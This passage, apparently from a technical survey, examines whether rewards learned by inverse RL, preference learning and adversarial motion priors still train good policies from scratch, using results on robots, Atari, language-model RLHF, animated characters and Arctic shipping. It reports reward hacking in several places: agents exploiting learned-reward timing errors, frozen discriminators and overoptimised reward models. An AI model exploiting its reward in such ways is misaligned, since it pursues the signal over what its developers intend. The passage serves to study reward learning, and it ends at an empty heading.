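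EAIRL's results are consistent with the theorem that a fully disentangled reward can't depend on actions. The theorem covers every possible change of dynamics when the true reward depends only on the state, while EAIRL was tested on only two changes. It is unclear why EAIRL improves on state-action AIRL, because it changes both the shaping function and the policy's training, and either could explain the improvement.

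### The better imitator and the more portable reward

AIRL works with any RL algorithm, and many later studies replaced TRPO with SAC because it needs fewer environment steps. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of algorithm affects the learned reward. AIRL with SAC was clearly better at imitation than AIRL with PPO. On four simulated robots (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah), it learned faster and came close to the expert. The SAC version also made several policy updates after each discriminator update, so the improvement may not be due to SAC alone.

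The ranking reversed for transfer. Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with PPO and with SAC, then trained new policies on each reward with both algorithms. They compared the four combinations on the two original transfer tests, two more complicated mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. In all five tests, learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best, and nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Policies trained on rewards learned with SAC did poorly, whichever algorithm trained them.

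The target runs show that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a reward seems good or bad. In most of the tests, retraining with SAC on a reward learned with PPO produced a much better policy than retraining with PPO on the same reward. An experimenter who used only PPO in the target environment might have blamed the reward for a failure of optimisation.

Zhang and colleagues explain the trouble with SAC by its entropy bonus. If α is the entropy weight, they show that the learned reward differs from the true one by the usual shaping plus

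γ α E[ log π*(a′ | s′) ],

which depends on how randomly the optimal policy acts in the next state, and so on the source dynamics. But their derivation assumes that the expert maximises the true reward without an entropy bonus while the learner has one. If both have the same bonus, as in Fu and colleagues' proof, the extra term cancels. AIRL's training signal, f − log π, also contains an entropy bonus already, whichever algorithm optimises it. The experiments are therefore better evidence against SAC than the theory is.

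In discussing imitation, Zhang and colleagues argue that a bad reward can't produce a good policy, so ensuring that the policy is good is enough. This would make the retraining test unnecessary in the source environment, but they overlook the long sequence of earlier rewards that trained the co-trained policy. Their transfer results also weaken the argument, although they compared imitation and transfer on different tasks.

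### What a transfer test adds and confuses

A transfer test can expose a reward that encodes only the expert's policy, such as the log of the expert's action probabilities. This kind of reward can pass a test in the original environment but fails when the wall moves or the buttons change places. The disabled ant's new gait is therefore more informative than another good score on the intact ant would be.

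A failure in the target environment is harder to interpret. All three AIRL studies above trained a policy there on the true reward, which shows what score was achievable. None reports training a fresh policy in the source environment, so they can't show whether a failed reward had ever worked.

GAN-GCL's rewards failed on the disabled ant, but its co-trained policy had scored only 461 on the intact ant, against the expert's 1,538. Fu and colleagues say that it performed badly even on the original task, so we can learn little from its failure on the disabled ant about the effect of changing the dynamics. State-action AIRL is harder to judge. Its co-trained policy imitated well, and in theory its reward should depend on the dynamics, but without a source run we can't tell how much of its failure on the disabled ant would also have appeared on the intact one.

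Ni and colleagues, who developed f-IRL, and Sapora and colleagues, who developed EvIL, ran both tests on their own methods' rewards, and the rewards carried over to altered robots. The most direct comparison across methods is in *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

### Judging the reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL drops the discriminator. The policy takes one PPO step on the current reward, and the algorithm then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states:

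loss = average of ( π_θ′(s) − a )².

Here a is the expert's action and θ′ stands for the policy's parameters after the step. Since θ′ depends on the reward, the chain rule gives the effect of each reward parameter on the loss:

d loss / dψ = ( d loss / dθ′ ) × ( dθ′ / dψ ),

where ψ stands for the reward's parameters. The reward then changes in the direction that would have made the policy step bring the actions closer to the expert's. The PPO step uses states that the policy reached through its own exploration, so the reward has to give useful guidance away from the demonstrations too.

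This objective is still weaker than a retraining test. The policy carries over from one round to the next and takes only one step per reward update, so the loss favours a reward that improves the current policy. The loss does not require the final reward to train a policy from scratch.

Szot and colleagues first used a task in which a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre, with four demonstrations starting from the four corners. They trained fresh policies from the same starting positions and from new ones that didn't overlap with them. A second version of the task added an obstacle. The runs from new positions kept the same dynamics, so they test the reward's coverage of new states more than its independence from the dynamics. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three seeds. "MaxEnt" is maximum-entropy IRL that uses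 an exact calculation instead of sampling and trains no policy alongside the reward.

| Method | Open: co-trained | Open: fresh, old starts | Open: fresh, new starts | Obstacle: co-trained | Obstacle: fresh, old starts | Obstacle: fresh, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
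| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| MaxEnt | – | 0.30 | 0.36 | – | 1.07 | 0.83 |

On the open plane, guided cost learning had the best co-trained policy, but policies retrained from scratch on its reward did worst. They failed even from the old starting positions, so their poor results in the last column aren't evidence of a problem specific to new ones. With AIRL and f-IRL, retrained policies did well from the old starts and got worse only when the starts changed.

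AIRL's reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave a policy starting between the arms of the X almost no indication of which way to move. When Szot and colleagues trained the policy for 15 million environment steps instead of 5 million, it reached a distance of 0.08, the same as from the original starting positions, so most of AIRL's apparent failure to transfer was slow learning.

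The obstacle caused problems for BC-IRL too. The policy's distance from the goal rose from 0.08 for the co-trained policy to 0.62 for fresh policies with the same starts, and to 0.79 for fresh policies with new starts. About three-quarters of the increase therefore appeared before the starts changed. All of AIRL's increase also appeared at that stage, while most of f-IRL's came with the new starts. The uncertainty is large, since BC-IRL's figure of 0.62 has a standard error of 0.60. The fresh policies also trained for only 5 million steps, compared with 15 million during reward learning, so some may have needed more training. A hand-written reward for reaching the goal also failed, because the policy rarely reached it, but one that rewarded every reduction in distance did better than BC-IRL's.

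The gap between the methods was clearer on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. Szot and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 metres wide. They report that new policies trained from scratch on the same range of goals succeeded 100 per cent of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 96 per cent with AIRL's. They then enlarged the cube to 0.4 metres, where the success rates were 100 and 94 per cent, and to 0.55 metres, where they were 76 and 34 per cent. The original cube fills less than 5 per cent of the largest one, so nearly all the goals in that test were new. Because AIRL's reward worked well in the two smaller cubes, its failure in the largest is more likely due to poor coverage than to a reward that never worked.

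At 0.4 metres, retraining on AIRL's reward worked much better than reusing its co-trained policy, which succeeded only 57 per cent of the time. At 0.55 metres, the co-trained policy did slightly better than retraining, succeeding 38 per cent of the time. Szot and colleagues also tried continuing to train the co-trained policy on the frozen reward. In the mildest test with the original region excluded, AIRL succeeded only 5 per cent of the time with this method, although policies trained from scratch on the same reward nearly always succeeded. For BC-IRL, starting from the co-trained policy instead of from scratch made little difference.

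## Retraining on rewards learned from preferences

Researchers have found fresh policies failing on rewards learned from preferences in video games, on a simulated robot and in a small grid, after the co-trained policies had done well. Adversarial rewards can fail because the discriminator's output becomes flat as imitation succeeds, but a reward learned from preferences has no discriminator. The labeller's choices record which behaviour is better, not which behaviour is the expert's, and they stay in the training data however good the policy becomes.

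### From comparisons to a reward

The labeller watches two short clips of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, predicts that choice from a reward function:

P(σ₁ preferred) = exp R(σ₁) / ( exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂) ),

where R(σ) is the sum of the rewards over the steps of the clip. Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do totals of 103 and 101, because only the difference matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the reward, the algorithm adjusts a neural network until the formula gives the labeller's actual choices a high probability.

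McKinney and colleagues divide each round of the training loop into four phases: the current policy generates clips, the labeller compares pairs of them, the reward network fits the comparisons, and RL trains the policy further on the updated reward.

Comparisons constrain the reward more tightly than demonstrations do. An undiscounted shaping term adds Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a clip's total reward. Clips start and end in different states, so the term changes the predicted choices, and enough comparisons would reveal it. Ambiguity is therefore less likely to cause failure here than in IRL. But comparisons, like demonstrations, don't constrain the reward in states missing from the data.

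### Early observations

Christiano and colleagues trained policies this way on simulated robots and Atari games, then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers explain that the policy's behaviour shifts during training, so a reward fitted to early clips captures only part of the goal.

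This was not a retraining test, because the reward had never been trained on clips of skilled behaviour. A fresh policy usually meets the opposite gap in coverage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the retraining test on nine games. Their policies started by imitating an expert player and then trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. Over the whole run, the labeller compared up to 6,800 pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most of the experiments, a program acted as the labeller and chose the clip with the higher game score.

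For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent had the finished reward from the start, which should have made the task easier, but in no game did it do significantly better than the original agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. During training, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, so RL had successfully optimised an incorrect reward.

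Ibarz and colleagues chose those three games because they are hard to explore. Points are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain none, and the labeller can only mark them as equally good.

The frozen rewards had seemed accurate on the co-trained policy's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 1,000 steps, and the two agreed well for Hero and Montezuma's Revenge when the program supplied the labels. The agreement was generally looser over 25 steps, the length of a clip. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited the learned reward's imprecise timing.

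Suppose collecting a jewel is worth 1 point, but the reward model instead gives 0.1 for each of the ten steps leading up to it. A clip that shows the whole approach has the correct total, and a skilled policy always completes the approach, so its clips rarely reveal the error. But a policy trained from scratch can stand next to the jewel and earn 0.1 per step indefinitely without ever picking it up.

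While the labeller was still comparing new clips, performance sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, but further updates corrected the reward, as in the corner example. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen. They took this as evidence that online feedback works, and advised keeping a person in the training loop. That advice is reasonable for training a policy to play Atari, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the reward.

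### More training for one policy, less for the next

McKinney and colleagues point out that the Atari test took up half a page and didn't examine what makes the failures more or less severe. Their own main experiment varied one factor, how much RL the co-trained policy received between rounds of labelling.

The task was HalfCheetah, where the ground-truth reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program labelled the clips by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the ground-truth reward and sampling each choice from the resulting probabilities. The labels therefore fitted the model's assumptions exactly, so human error or inconsistency can't explain the results. Every run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. Depending on the setting, the co-trained policy trained for 1 million to 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each setting,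 McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five policies from scratch on each.

With more training, the co-trained policy's return rose, but the fresh policies' returns fell. A researcher who chose the training budget by the co-trained policy's return would have picked 8 million steps, which produced the worst reward for training a new policy.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a reward network trained mostly on good behaviour overfits to it and gives poor guidance to a policy that starts at random. In the comparisons from an example run with 8 million steps, most clips showed behaviour with a high ground-truth reward, whereas in a run with 1 million steps the clips were spread across the whole range of rewards.

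A rough calculation shows how the budget could have this effect. Each round has 40 comparisons. If the policy needs 800,000 steps to become competent, the slow schedule uses 40 rounds, or 1,600 comparisons, on clips from before that point. The fast schedule uses five rounds, or 200 comparisons, on such clips, leaving 1,800 to compare competent runs with each other.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested, since the experiment changed the training budget and not the clips. One could test it directly by adding clips of untrained behaviour to the fast schedule and checking whether the fresh policies recover. The random resets in IRL++ did something similar for adversarial rewards, with good results. The HalfCheetah scores also don't show whether the rewards learned with large budgets were wrong or just hard to learn from.

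The result only appears to conflict with the theory of double loops, which favours training the policy thoroughly on each reward. A double loop's guarantee depends on finding the best policy for the current reward, however much that policy differs from the existing one. In HalfCheetah, the policy carried over from round to round. Extra training made it better at what it already did, and gave it little incentive to return to the states where a policy starting from scratch would struggle.

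### Two small grids

The other experiments by McKinney and colleagues used grids small enough to solve directly, so slow learning can't explain a failure there.

One environment was a 20×20 grid divided in half by a wall with a narrow gap. The ground-truth reward favoured staying in the inside half. The co-trained policies mostly stayed there, so few clips came from the outside half. McKinney and colleagues ran 20 seeds with a single reward network and 20 with an ensemble of five. They trained each network in the ensemble on its own random resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them.

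With a single network, some fresh policies did much better than the co-trained ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the ensemble, every fresh policy did at least as well as the co-trained one. Using an ensemble instead of a single network made almost no difference to the co-trained policies, so evaluating only those policies would not have shown its benefit.

The single networks had produced spurious high rewards in the outside half. When one of these exceeded every reward inside, the best policy went to that square and stayed. Averaging several networks lowers these spurious rewards. Suppose the inside is worth 1 and the outside 0, and a single network's errors in 200 outside squares are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The largest error will typically be about 1.1, which is high enough to make a policy go outside. Averaging five independent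 networks reduces it to about 0.5. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all five networks make.

The ensemble's success is consistent with the Atari results, because Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network. But that success doesn't show that an ensemble would have fixed the problem in Hero or Private Eye, which may have been the timing of rewards near the policy's usual route.

In the other grid, 10×10 with a reward for reaching one corner, McKinney and colleagues varied the training budget again. This time, both kinds of policy improved at first and then levelled off, and the fresh ones did slightly better. After 400,000 steps the learned reward moved away from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance, but this had no visible effect on behaviour.

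McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the co-trained policy either becomes optimal for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. In the first case, in-loop evaluation and the retraining test measure the same thing, and in the second, both give poor results. The partial decline seen in HalfCheetah requires an environment where the policy can be good without being optimal for its reward.

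They caution that these findings may not generalize, because the environments and ground-truth rewards were simple. HalfCheetah's reward, for example, is close to a linear function of its inputs. They say it is unclear whether the failures in Atari have the same cause, and that ensembles or shorter training of the co-trained policy may not help at a larger scale.

### Rewards that start from a human's draft

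*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports more favourable results. In its method, PBRR, a person writes a draft reward, and a neural network g learns from comparisons a correction to add to it. In a traffic simulation, for example, the draft rewards a high average speed, so the self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep other vehicles from joining the motorway.

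In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward and has the labeller compare the policy's trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry fit with two penalties. The first keeps the correction g near zero on both trajectories when the draft reward ranks them correctly. The second keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory when the draft ranks them wrongly. The correction therefore mostly lowers the reward for bad behaviour instead of raising it for good behaviour. Both penalties weaken over the rounds.

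The paper cites McKinney and colleagues as its reason for running the retraining test described earlier. The test covered traffic control, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. New policies came close to the best achievable performance on all three tasks. With longer training, the pandemic policy improved further, the traffic policy did not get worse and the insulin policy deteriorated.

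Two features of PBRR could explain the good results. The penalties favour the human's draft reward wherever the comparisons give no reason to change it, so the reward depends less on how a network extrapolates. The reference policy also supplies contrasting behaviour in every round, so the data can't consist only of clips from one increasingly skilled policy. But the test covered three seeds and only PBRR's own rewards. Without retraining on ordinary preference-learned rewards in the same environments, we can't tell how much of the success is due to the method and how much to the tasks.

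Unlike in the other tasks, the draft reward in the insulin task undervalues good treatment because of the cost. This may matter because PBRR's penalties suit a draft that overvalues bad behaviour. PBRR still beat the other methods on this task at the normal training length.

The paper advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. That is sensible for anyone who must use such a reward, but it means the reward works only with a stopping rule. Even then, a more powerful RL algorithm could reach the harmful behaviour within the same number of steps.

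### Restarting the policy between rounds

In HalfCheetah, a policy carried over between rounds produced poor data for the reward. Language model developers face a related choice when they repeat the RLHF cycle. They can continue training the latest policy on each new reward model or restart from the original model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compares these options over four rounds. The policy is a language model with 410 million parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the latest policy answers 1,000 prompts twice, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human labellers, picks the better answer. A small reward model then trains on these comparisons, and PPO trains the policy on the small model's rewards for 6,000 steps. The paper also tests a third option, which starts each round from weights between the previous round's starting and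 final weights.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued training without a restart exploited the reward model in the second round and never recovered. Their average score from the larger model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies whose reward models were trained on the same mixture of old and new comparisons improved in every round. The intermediate option improved steadily on average, but it didn't match restarting and couldn't recover the worst runs.

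The paper attributes the failure of continued training partly to falling entropy. After prolonged optimisation, the policy gives nearly the same answers each time, so even a better reward model has few different answers to score, and the policy learns little from it. If this is right, the problem here is the co-trained policy, whereas in HalfCheetah it was the reward. Training a restarted policy on the final reward model from a continued run would show whether that reward was also at fault, but the comparison didn't include this.

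A restarted language model also has an easier task than a fresh policy in HalfCheetah, because it starts from the fine-tuned model that wrote the first round's answers rather than from random weights. If the developer keeps all the comparisons, a quarter of the final reward model's data comes from that starting model. Keeping them all gave the best results in the study, better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample.

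The drawbacks of restarting are that it discards the previous round's policy training and limits how far the policy can move from the original model. The intermediate option did considerably better with a larger reward model, and the paper suggests it might match or overtake restarting if the cycle ran for more rounds.

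## Retraining tests in character animation, language models and ship routing

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the ground-truth reward and could score every policy on it. Applied researchers rarely have one, because nobody can write a formula for a natural walk, a helpful answer or a sensible route through sea ice. They instead score a policy trained from scratch with a substitute, such as a classifier of movement styles, the distance from a recorded motion or the share of ships that arrive. A policy can do well on such a measure and still fail to reproduce much of the expert's behavior.

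### One discriminator for each character

Animators want simulated characters that obey physics and still move like people. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses two rewards. A simple hand-written reward specifies the task, such as walking to a target and punching it. A discriminator, trained to tell the character's movements from those in a set of motion clips, supplies a reward for style. It scores single transitions from one body state to the next, so the clips need no labels and no record of the forces that produced each movement.

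In adversarial motion priors (AMP), the prior is a discriminator that measures how closely a movement resembles the motion clips, whatever the task. AMP trains the discriminator jointly with each policy, so a new task needs a new discriminator, and the studio has to keep the clips to train it.

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reuses a discriminator without updating it. The lower layer of its two-layer controller turns a short code for a skill into joint movements. This layer and the discriminator trained together on 187 clips, about half an hour of motion, over roughly ten years of simulated time. Each task gets a new upper layer, which picks a skill code six times a second. The upper layer trains on the task reward plus a style reward from the frozen discriminator, −log(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that a movement came from the clips.

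Peng and colleagues, citing AMP, note that a policy trained against a fixed discriminator often exploits the discriminator's quirks and moves unnaturally. They found that their system largely avoided this because its lower layer limits the movements the character can make.

The coverage argument supports the same conclusion. The discriminator trained on the lower layer's movements, so the upper layer can't easily lead the character into states where the scores are badly wrong. The upper layer can still switch skills so abruptly that the character jitters, which the frozen discriminator is meant to discourage. But most of the controller is the co-trained policy. ASE therefore shows that a frozen discriminator can help when something else keeps the policy close to familiar movements, although it doesn't test whether the discriminator could train a controller from scratch.

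Task scores alone would not reveal unnatural movement. On a task that required reaching a location, policies trained from scratch without the lower layer scored 0.67 and ASE scored 0.45. The policies trained from scratch reached the target faster by throwing themselves towards it.

### The same task with a frozen discriminator

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used AMP to train a policy and a discriminator together, then froze the discriminator and trained new policies on it for the same task. They compared the results with ordinary AMP and with SMP, their own method, which trains new policies on a fixed reward of a different kind.

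The table gives the averages. Task returns range from 0 to 1. A separate classifier measures style accuracy. Tracking error is the distance between the character's body and the recorded motion, measured after aligning the two in time.

| Test | Task reward only | AMP, co-trained | AMP, frozen | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 styles: style accuracy | – | 96.2% | 20.5% | 96.2% |
| 12 styles: task return | – | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
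| Steering: task return | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a location: task return | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodgeball: task return | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed: task return | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |
| Six single clips: tracking error | – | 0.046 m | 0.246 m | 0.046 m |

In the first test, a humanoid had to walk to a target in a particular style, such as with high knees or like a zombie. The fresh policies kept 88 per cent of the co-trained policies' task return but lost most of the style. For a style called HandsBetweenLegs, their task return was higher than that of AMP or SMP, but their style accuracy was zero. The robot arms in Meta-world failed in the same way.

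Results varied widely between runs, which the averages alone do not show. For the Chicken style, the mean accuracy was 30.6 per cent and the standard deviation 53.0 points. Three runs would give these figures if one reached about 92 per cent and the others scored zero. The figures for the Zombie style are consistent with two successes and one complete failure. Six of the 12 styles had a mean accuracy below 2 per cent, so failure was the usual result. However, a single lucky run could have made some discriminators look reusable.

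Mu and colleagues also observed that the frozen discriminator became less accurate as the new policy trained, and they concluded that the policy was exploiting the discriminator's errors. Falling accuracy alone doesn't prove this, because a discriminator also becomes less accurate when a policy imitates the clips well. The low style scores rule out good imitation as the explanation for most styles.

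In the next four tests, the discriminator also hurt task performance. Fresh policies did much worse at steering, reaching a location and matching a target speed than policies with no style reward. AMP weights the task and style rewards equally, so a policy that finds a posture the discriminator overrates can get a high total reward while neglecting the task. Mu and colleagues attribute the failures to the discriminator giving incorrect rewards for movements far outside its training data. The dodgeball test is less informative because AMP's co-trained policy had already failed at it.

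The single-clip tests had no task reward, so the new policies learned from the discriminator alone. Tracking error rose less for walking (from 0.028 to 0.044 metres) than for crawling (from 0.011 to 0.285 metres) or a cartwheel (from 0.043 to 0.419 metres).

Mu and colleagues say the results suggest that adversarial priors cannot be reused effectively, even for identical tasks. That conclusion fits AMP's discriminator, apart from the occasional successful run. It is too broad for adversarial methods in general, because the comparison did not include AIRL's separate reward function.

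### Rewards fitted before any policy exists

A discriminator's output depends on the policy it is trained against, so one remedy is to fit the reward to the demonstrations alone. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a point moving through an L-shaped maze. They plotted the reward for every possible move from one position at several stages of training. The adversarial reward changed as the policy changed, while the NEAR reward stayed the same. They also show an AMP walking policy that got noticeably worse partway through training before it learned the task.

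NEAR adds random noise to the expert's movements and trains a network on the noisy copies. The network gives each movement a number, called its energy, which is high near the expert's data. Training, which doesn't require a policy, adjusts the network so that the energy rises in the direction from each noisy copy back to the original. Heavy noise spreads the copies far from the data, so the energy can guide a policy that still moves badly, while light noise keeps them close and gives more precise guidance.

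RL starts with the heaviest noise level, switches to a lighter one when the policy has improved enough, and switches back if the policy gets worse. Diwan and colleagues report results comparable to AMP's on several measures. NEAR trains every policy from scratch on a finished reward, so in-loop evaluation is the same as the retraining test. However, the reward is not completely fixed because the noise level depends on the policy's progress, so anyone reusing it needs the switching rule as well as the network.

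SMP, short for score-matching motion priors, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. To score a movement, it works as follows:

1. Take ten consecutive frames of the character's motion.
2. Add random noise of a set strength.
3. Let the frozen network predict the noise.
4. Give a reward of exp(−w × error), where the error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise and w is a constant.

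The network has learned to predict noise on natural movements, so a large error suggests that the character's movement was unnatural.

A small calculation shows why the strength of the noise matters. Suppose that a single number describes a pose and that every pose in the data is 0. The character's pose is x, and adding noise ε gives

√c · x + √(1 − c) · ε,

where c is the share of the signal that remains. For data at 0, the best prediction of the noise is the noisy value divided by √(1 − c). When the pose is x, the squared error of that prediction is

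c x² / (1 − c).

With light noise (c = 0.9), the error is 9x², which penalises even small faults heavily. But the noisy version of a pose at x = 3 lies, on average, nine standard deviations from the centre of the network's training inputs at that noise level. A real network was not trained on such an input and may score it wrongly. With heavy noise (c = 0.1), the same pose is only one standard deviation away, so the prediction is more reliable, but the error is only x²/9, which barely penalises small faults.

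SMP therefore averages the errors at three of its 50 noise levels. Methods that use diffusion models to generate images often pick one level at random each time, but Mu and colleagues found that this would make the reward too erratic for RL.

Like the buffer and random resets in IRL++, the noisy copies train the reward on data away from good behaviour. Random noise around a good movement is still quite different from the flailing of an untrained humanoid, but in these experiments it was mostly a sufficient substitute. SMP matched AMP's average style accuracy and tracking error, and it did better on all four tasks in the second group. The clearest exception was skipping, where SMP's accuracy was 64.6 per cent and AMP's was 98.5. One diffusion model, trained on more than 20 hours of motion in 100 styles, provided SMP's reward for all 12 styles.

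SMP's reward may not account for all of this. The diffusion model also generates the starting poses for training episodes, so a new policy starts from natural movement and depends less on the reward being accurate for other kinds of movement. SMP is also slower. Training a high-knees policy to reach a location took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for AMP, although SMP's larger model covered all 100 styles.

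In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept SMP's network frozen on five humanoid tasks but added a small trainable network that adapts the reward to the current goal. If the target is far away, for example, running clips count for more than walking clips. This improved the return on all five tasks. But the added network needs the original clips and learns from the policy's attempts, so part of the reward again depends on the policy that trained with it.

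### Language models start from a trained policy

*IR³*, the language-model study, trains each new policy on a recovered reward, starting from the model as it was before alignment training. It reports that these policies recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the alignment gains and had win rates of 45.8 to 49.2 per cent in paired comparisons, where 50 would be an even match. On the ground-truth scores given earlier, retraining closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the expert model.

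Like the restarted policies in iterated RLHF, these policies start from the original model rather than from random weights. A language model with random weights produces strings of unrelated word fragments, and a reward learned from finished answers can't be expected to rank such strings sensibly. The original model already writes fluent sentences, so RL only has to make some of its answers more likely and others less likely.

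The result therefore shows that the recovered reward can repeat the last stage of training, but not that it could guide a policy through the kind of incompetent early behaviour that caused problems for the walking robots. As with ASE's lower layer, earlier training keeps the policy in a region where the reward is more likely to be accurate.

For most language-model developers this is the relevant test, because nobody trains a chatbot from random weights by RL. A harder but still realistic test would start from a different pretrained model, whose typical answers might be less like those the reward was learned from. Training for longer would also give the policy more chance to move away from those answers.

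### Arctic ships and a reversed result

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, found that new policies did far better than the one trained alongside the reward, the opposite of the usual pattern. They learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, using position signals from nine summer and autumn shipping seasons. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres wide. At every step, a ship can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The reward depends on 20 features describing the ice, the weather, the ship and its position relative to the destination.

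The study was mainly about whether each ship needs its own reward. PEMIRL, a method for learning from varied experts, infers a short numerical description of a ship from a few of its other voyages and feeds this description to the reward and the policy. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared it with the same model without the description, which they called AIRL. In both, the reward is the log-odds from the discriminator, without the policy term that Fu and colleagues built into AIRL's formula. The study also included a separate test of the original formula, under the name "canonical AIRL", and tests of GAIL and maximum causal entropy IRL with a linear reward.

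For the retraining test, they froze each reward and trained a new PPO policy for 200 rounds of 64 simulated voyages. They measured how often the policy reached the destination within 512 steps on voyages by ships absent from the training data. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds where the study reports them. The middle column is the average log-probability that each model gave to a ship's actual next move, so values closer to zero are better.

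| Source of the reward | Prediction of the next move | Fresh policy reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| Linear maximum-entropy IRL | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| AIRL, log-odds version | −1.49 | 59.1 ± 1.1% |
| PEMIRL | −1.62 | 59.2 ± 5.2% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 61.7 ± 10.6% |
| Canonical AIRL, state-only reward | −1.43 | 80.9 ± 6.1% |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35.0 ± 24.0% |

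PEMIRL's co-trained policy reached the destination on only 4.2 per cent of voyages, less than half the rate for random moves. Anyone judging the reward by that policy would have rejected it, although a policy retrained from scratch on the same reward arrived more than half the time. The study reports the co-trained policy's arrival rate only for PEMIRL, so it is unclear whether the two evaluation methods would also give opposite results for AIRL and GAIL.

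### How a failed policy can leave a useful reward

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but discriminator theory offers a possible explanation. A discriminator's log-odds become flat when the policy matches the expert. If the policy never gets close, the discriminator can still tell the two apart easily, and its output still favours the expert's behaviour.

In the earlier one-state example, where the expert picks A with probability 0.8, near-perfect imitation left a reward gap of only 0.014 between A and B. Suppose instead that the policy is stuck picking A with probability 0.1. The optimal log-odds are then log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 for A and log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 for B, a gap of 3.58. Small errors can't reverse a gap that large, so a fresh policy that isn't stuck will learn to pick A.

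For this to explain the shipping result, something other than the final reward must have held back the co-trained policy. It had more training than the fresh one, with 500 rounds of 64 voyages instead of 200. But its reward kept changing, and in each round it had to respond to 16 different ship descriptions. The fresh policy trained on a fixed reward, with one fixed description for each ship. Either difference could have made learning easier for the fresh policy. Saving PEMIRL's rewards throughout training and retraining a policy from scratch on each would show whether the reward became less useful as the co-trained policy improved.

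A reward can correct a bad policy without capturing much of what the expert wants. If the co-trained policy mostly wandered without arriving, the discriminator could separate it from real ships by rewarding movement towards the destination. The reward's inputs include the distance and bearing to the destination, so such a rule is easy to learn. It would produce many arrivals without reflecting how captains choose a route through the ice.

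In the maps of six test voyages, the fresh policies arrived by less direct routes than the real ships, which is consistent with this. Counting arrivals doesn't penalise detours. The average test voyage has about 85 steps and the limit is 512, so a ship can take about six times as long and still count as a success. A control run on a reward that depends only on the distance to the destination would show how much the learned rewards add.

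The linear reward failed for a different reason. At its peak, a new policy trained from scratch on it reached the destination on 38.5 per cent of voyages, but with further training the rate fell to 17.5 per cent. The policy had learned that it earned more reward by staying in high-reward waters than by arriving, which ends the voyage. If the test had stopped at the peak, the linear reward would have scored more than twice as high.

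Prediction was an unreliable guide to retraining in the results for PEMIRL's original code. Its model predicted ships' moves better than any other in the table, but one of its three rewards trained a policy that arrived 9.3 per cent of the time, about as often as one moving at random. That reward's values had grown into the thousands during training. Adding a shaping term raised the average arrival rate from 35 to 43 per cent, so slow learning may explain some of the failure, but results varied too much between seeds to be sure.

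### Why the same rewards produced unrealistic routes

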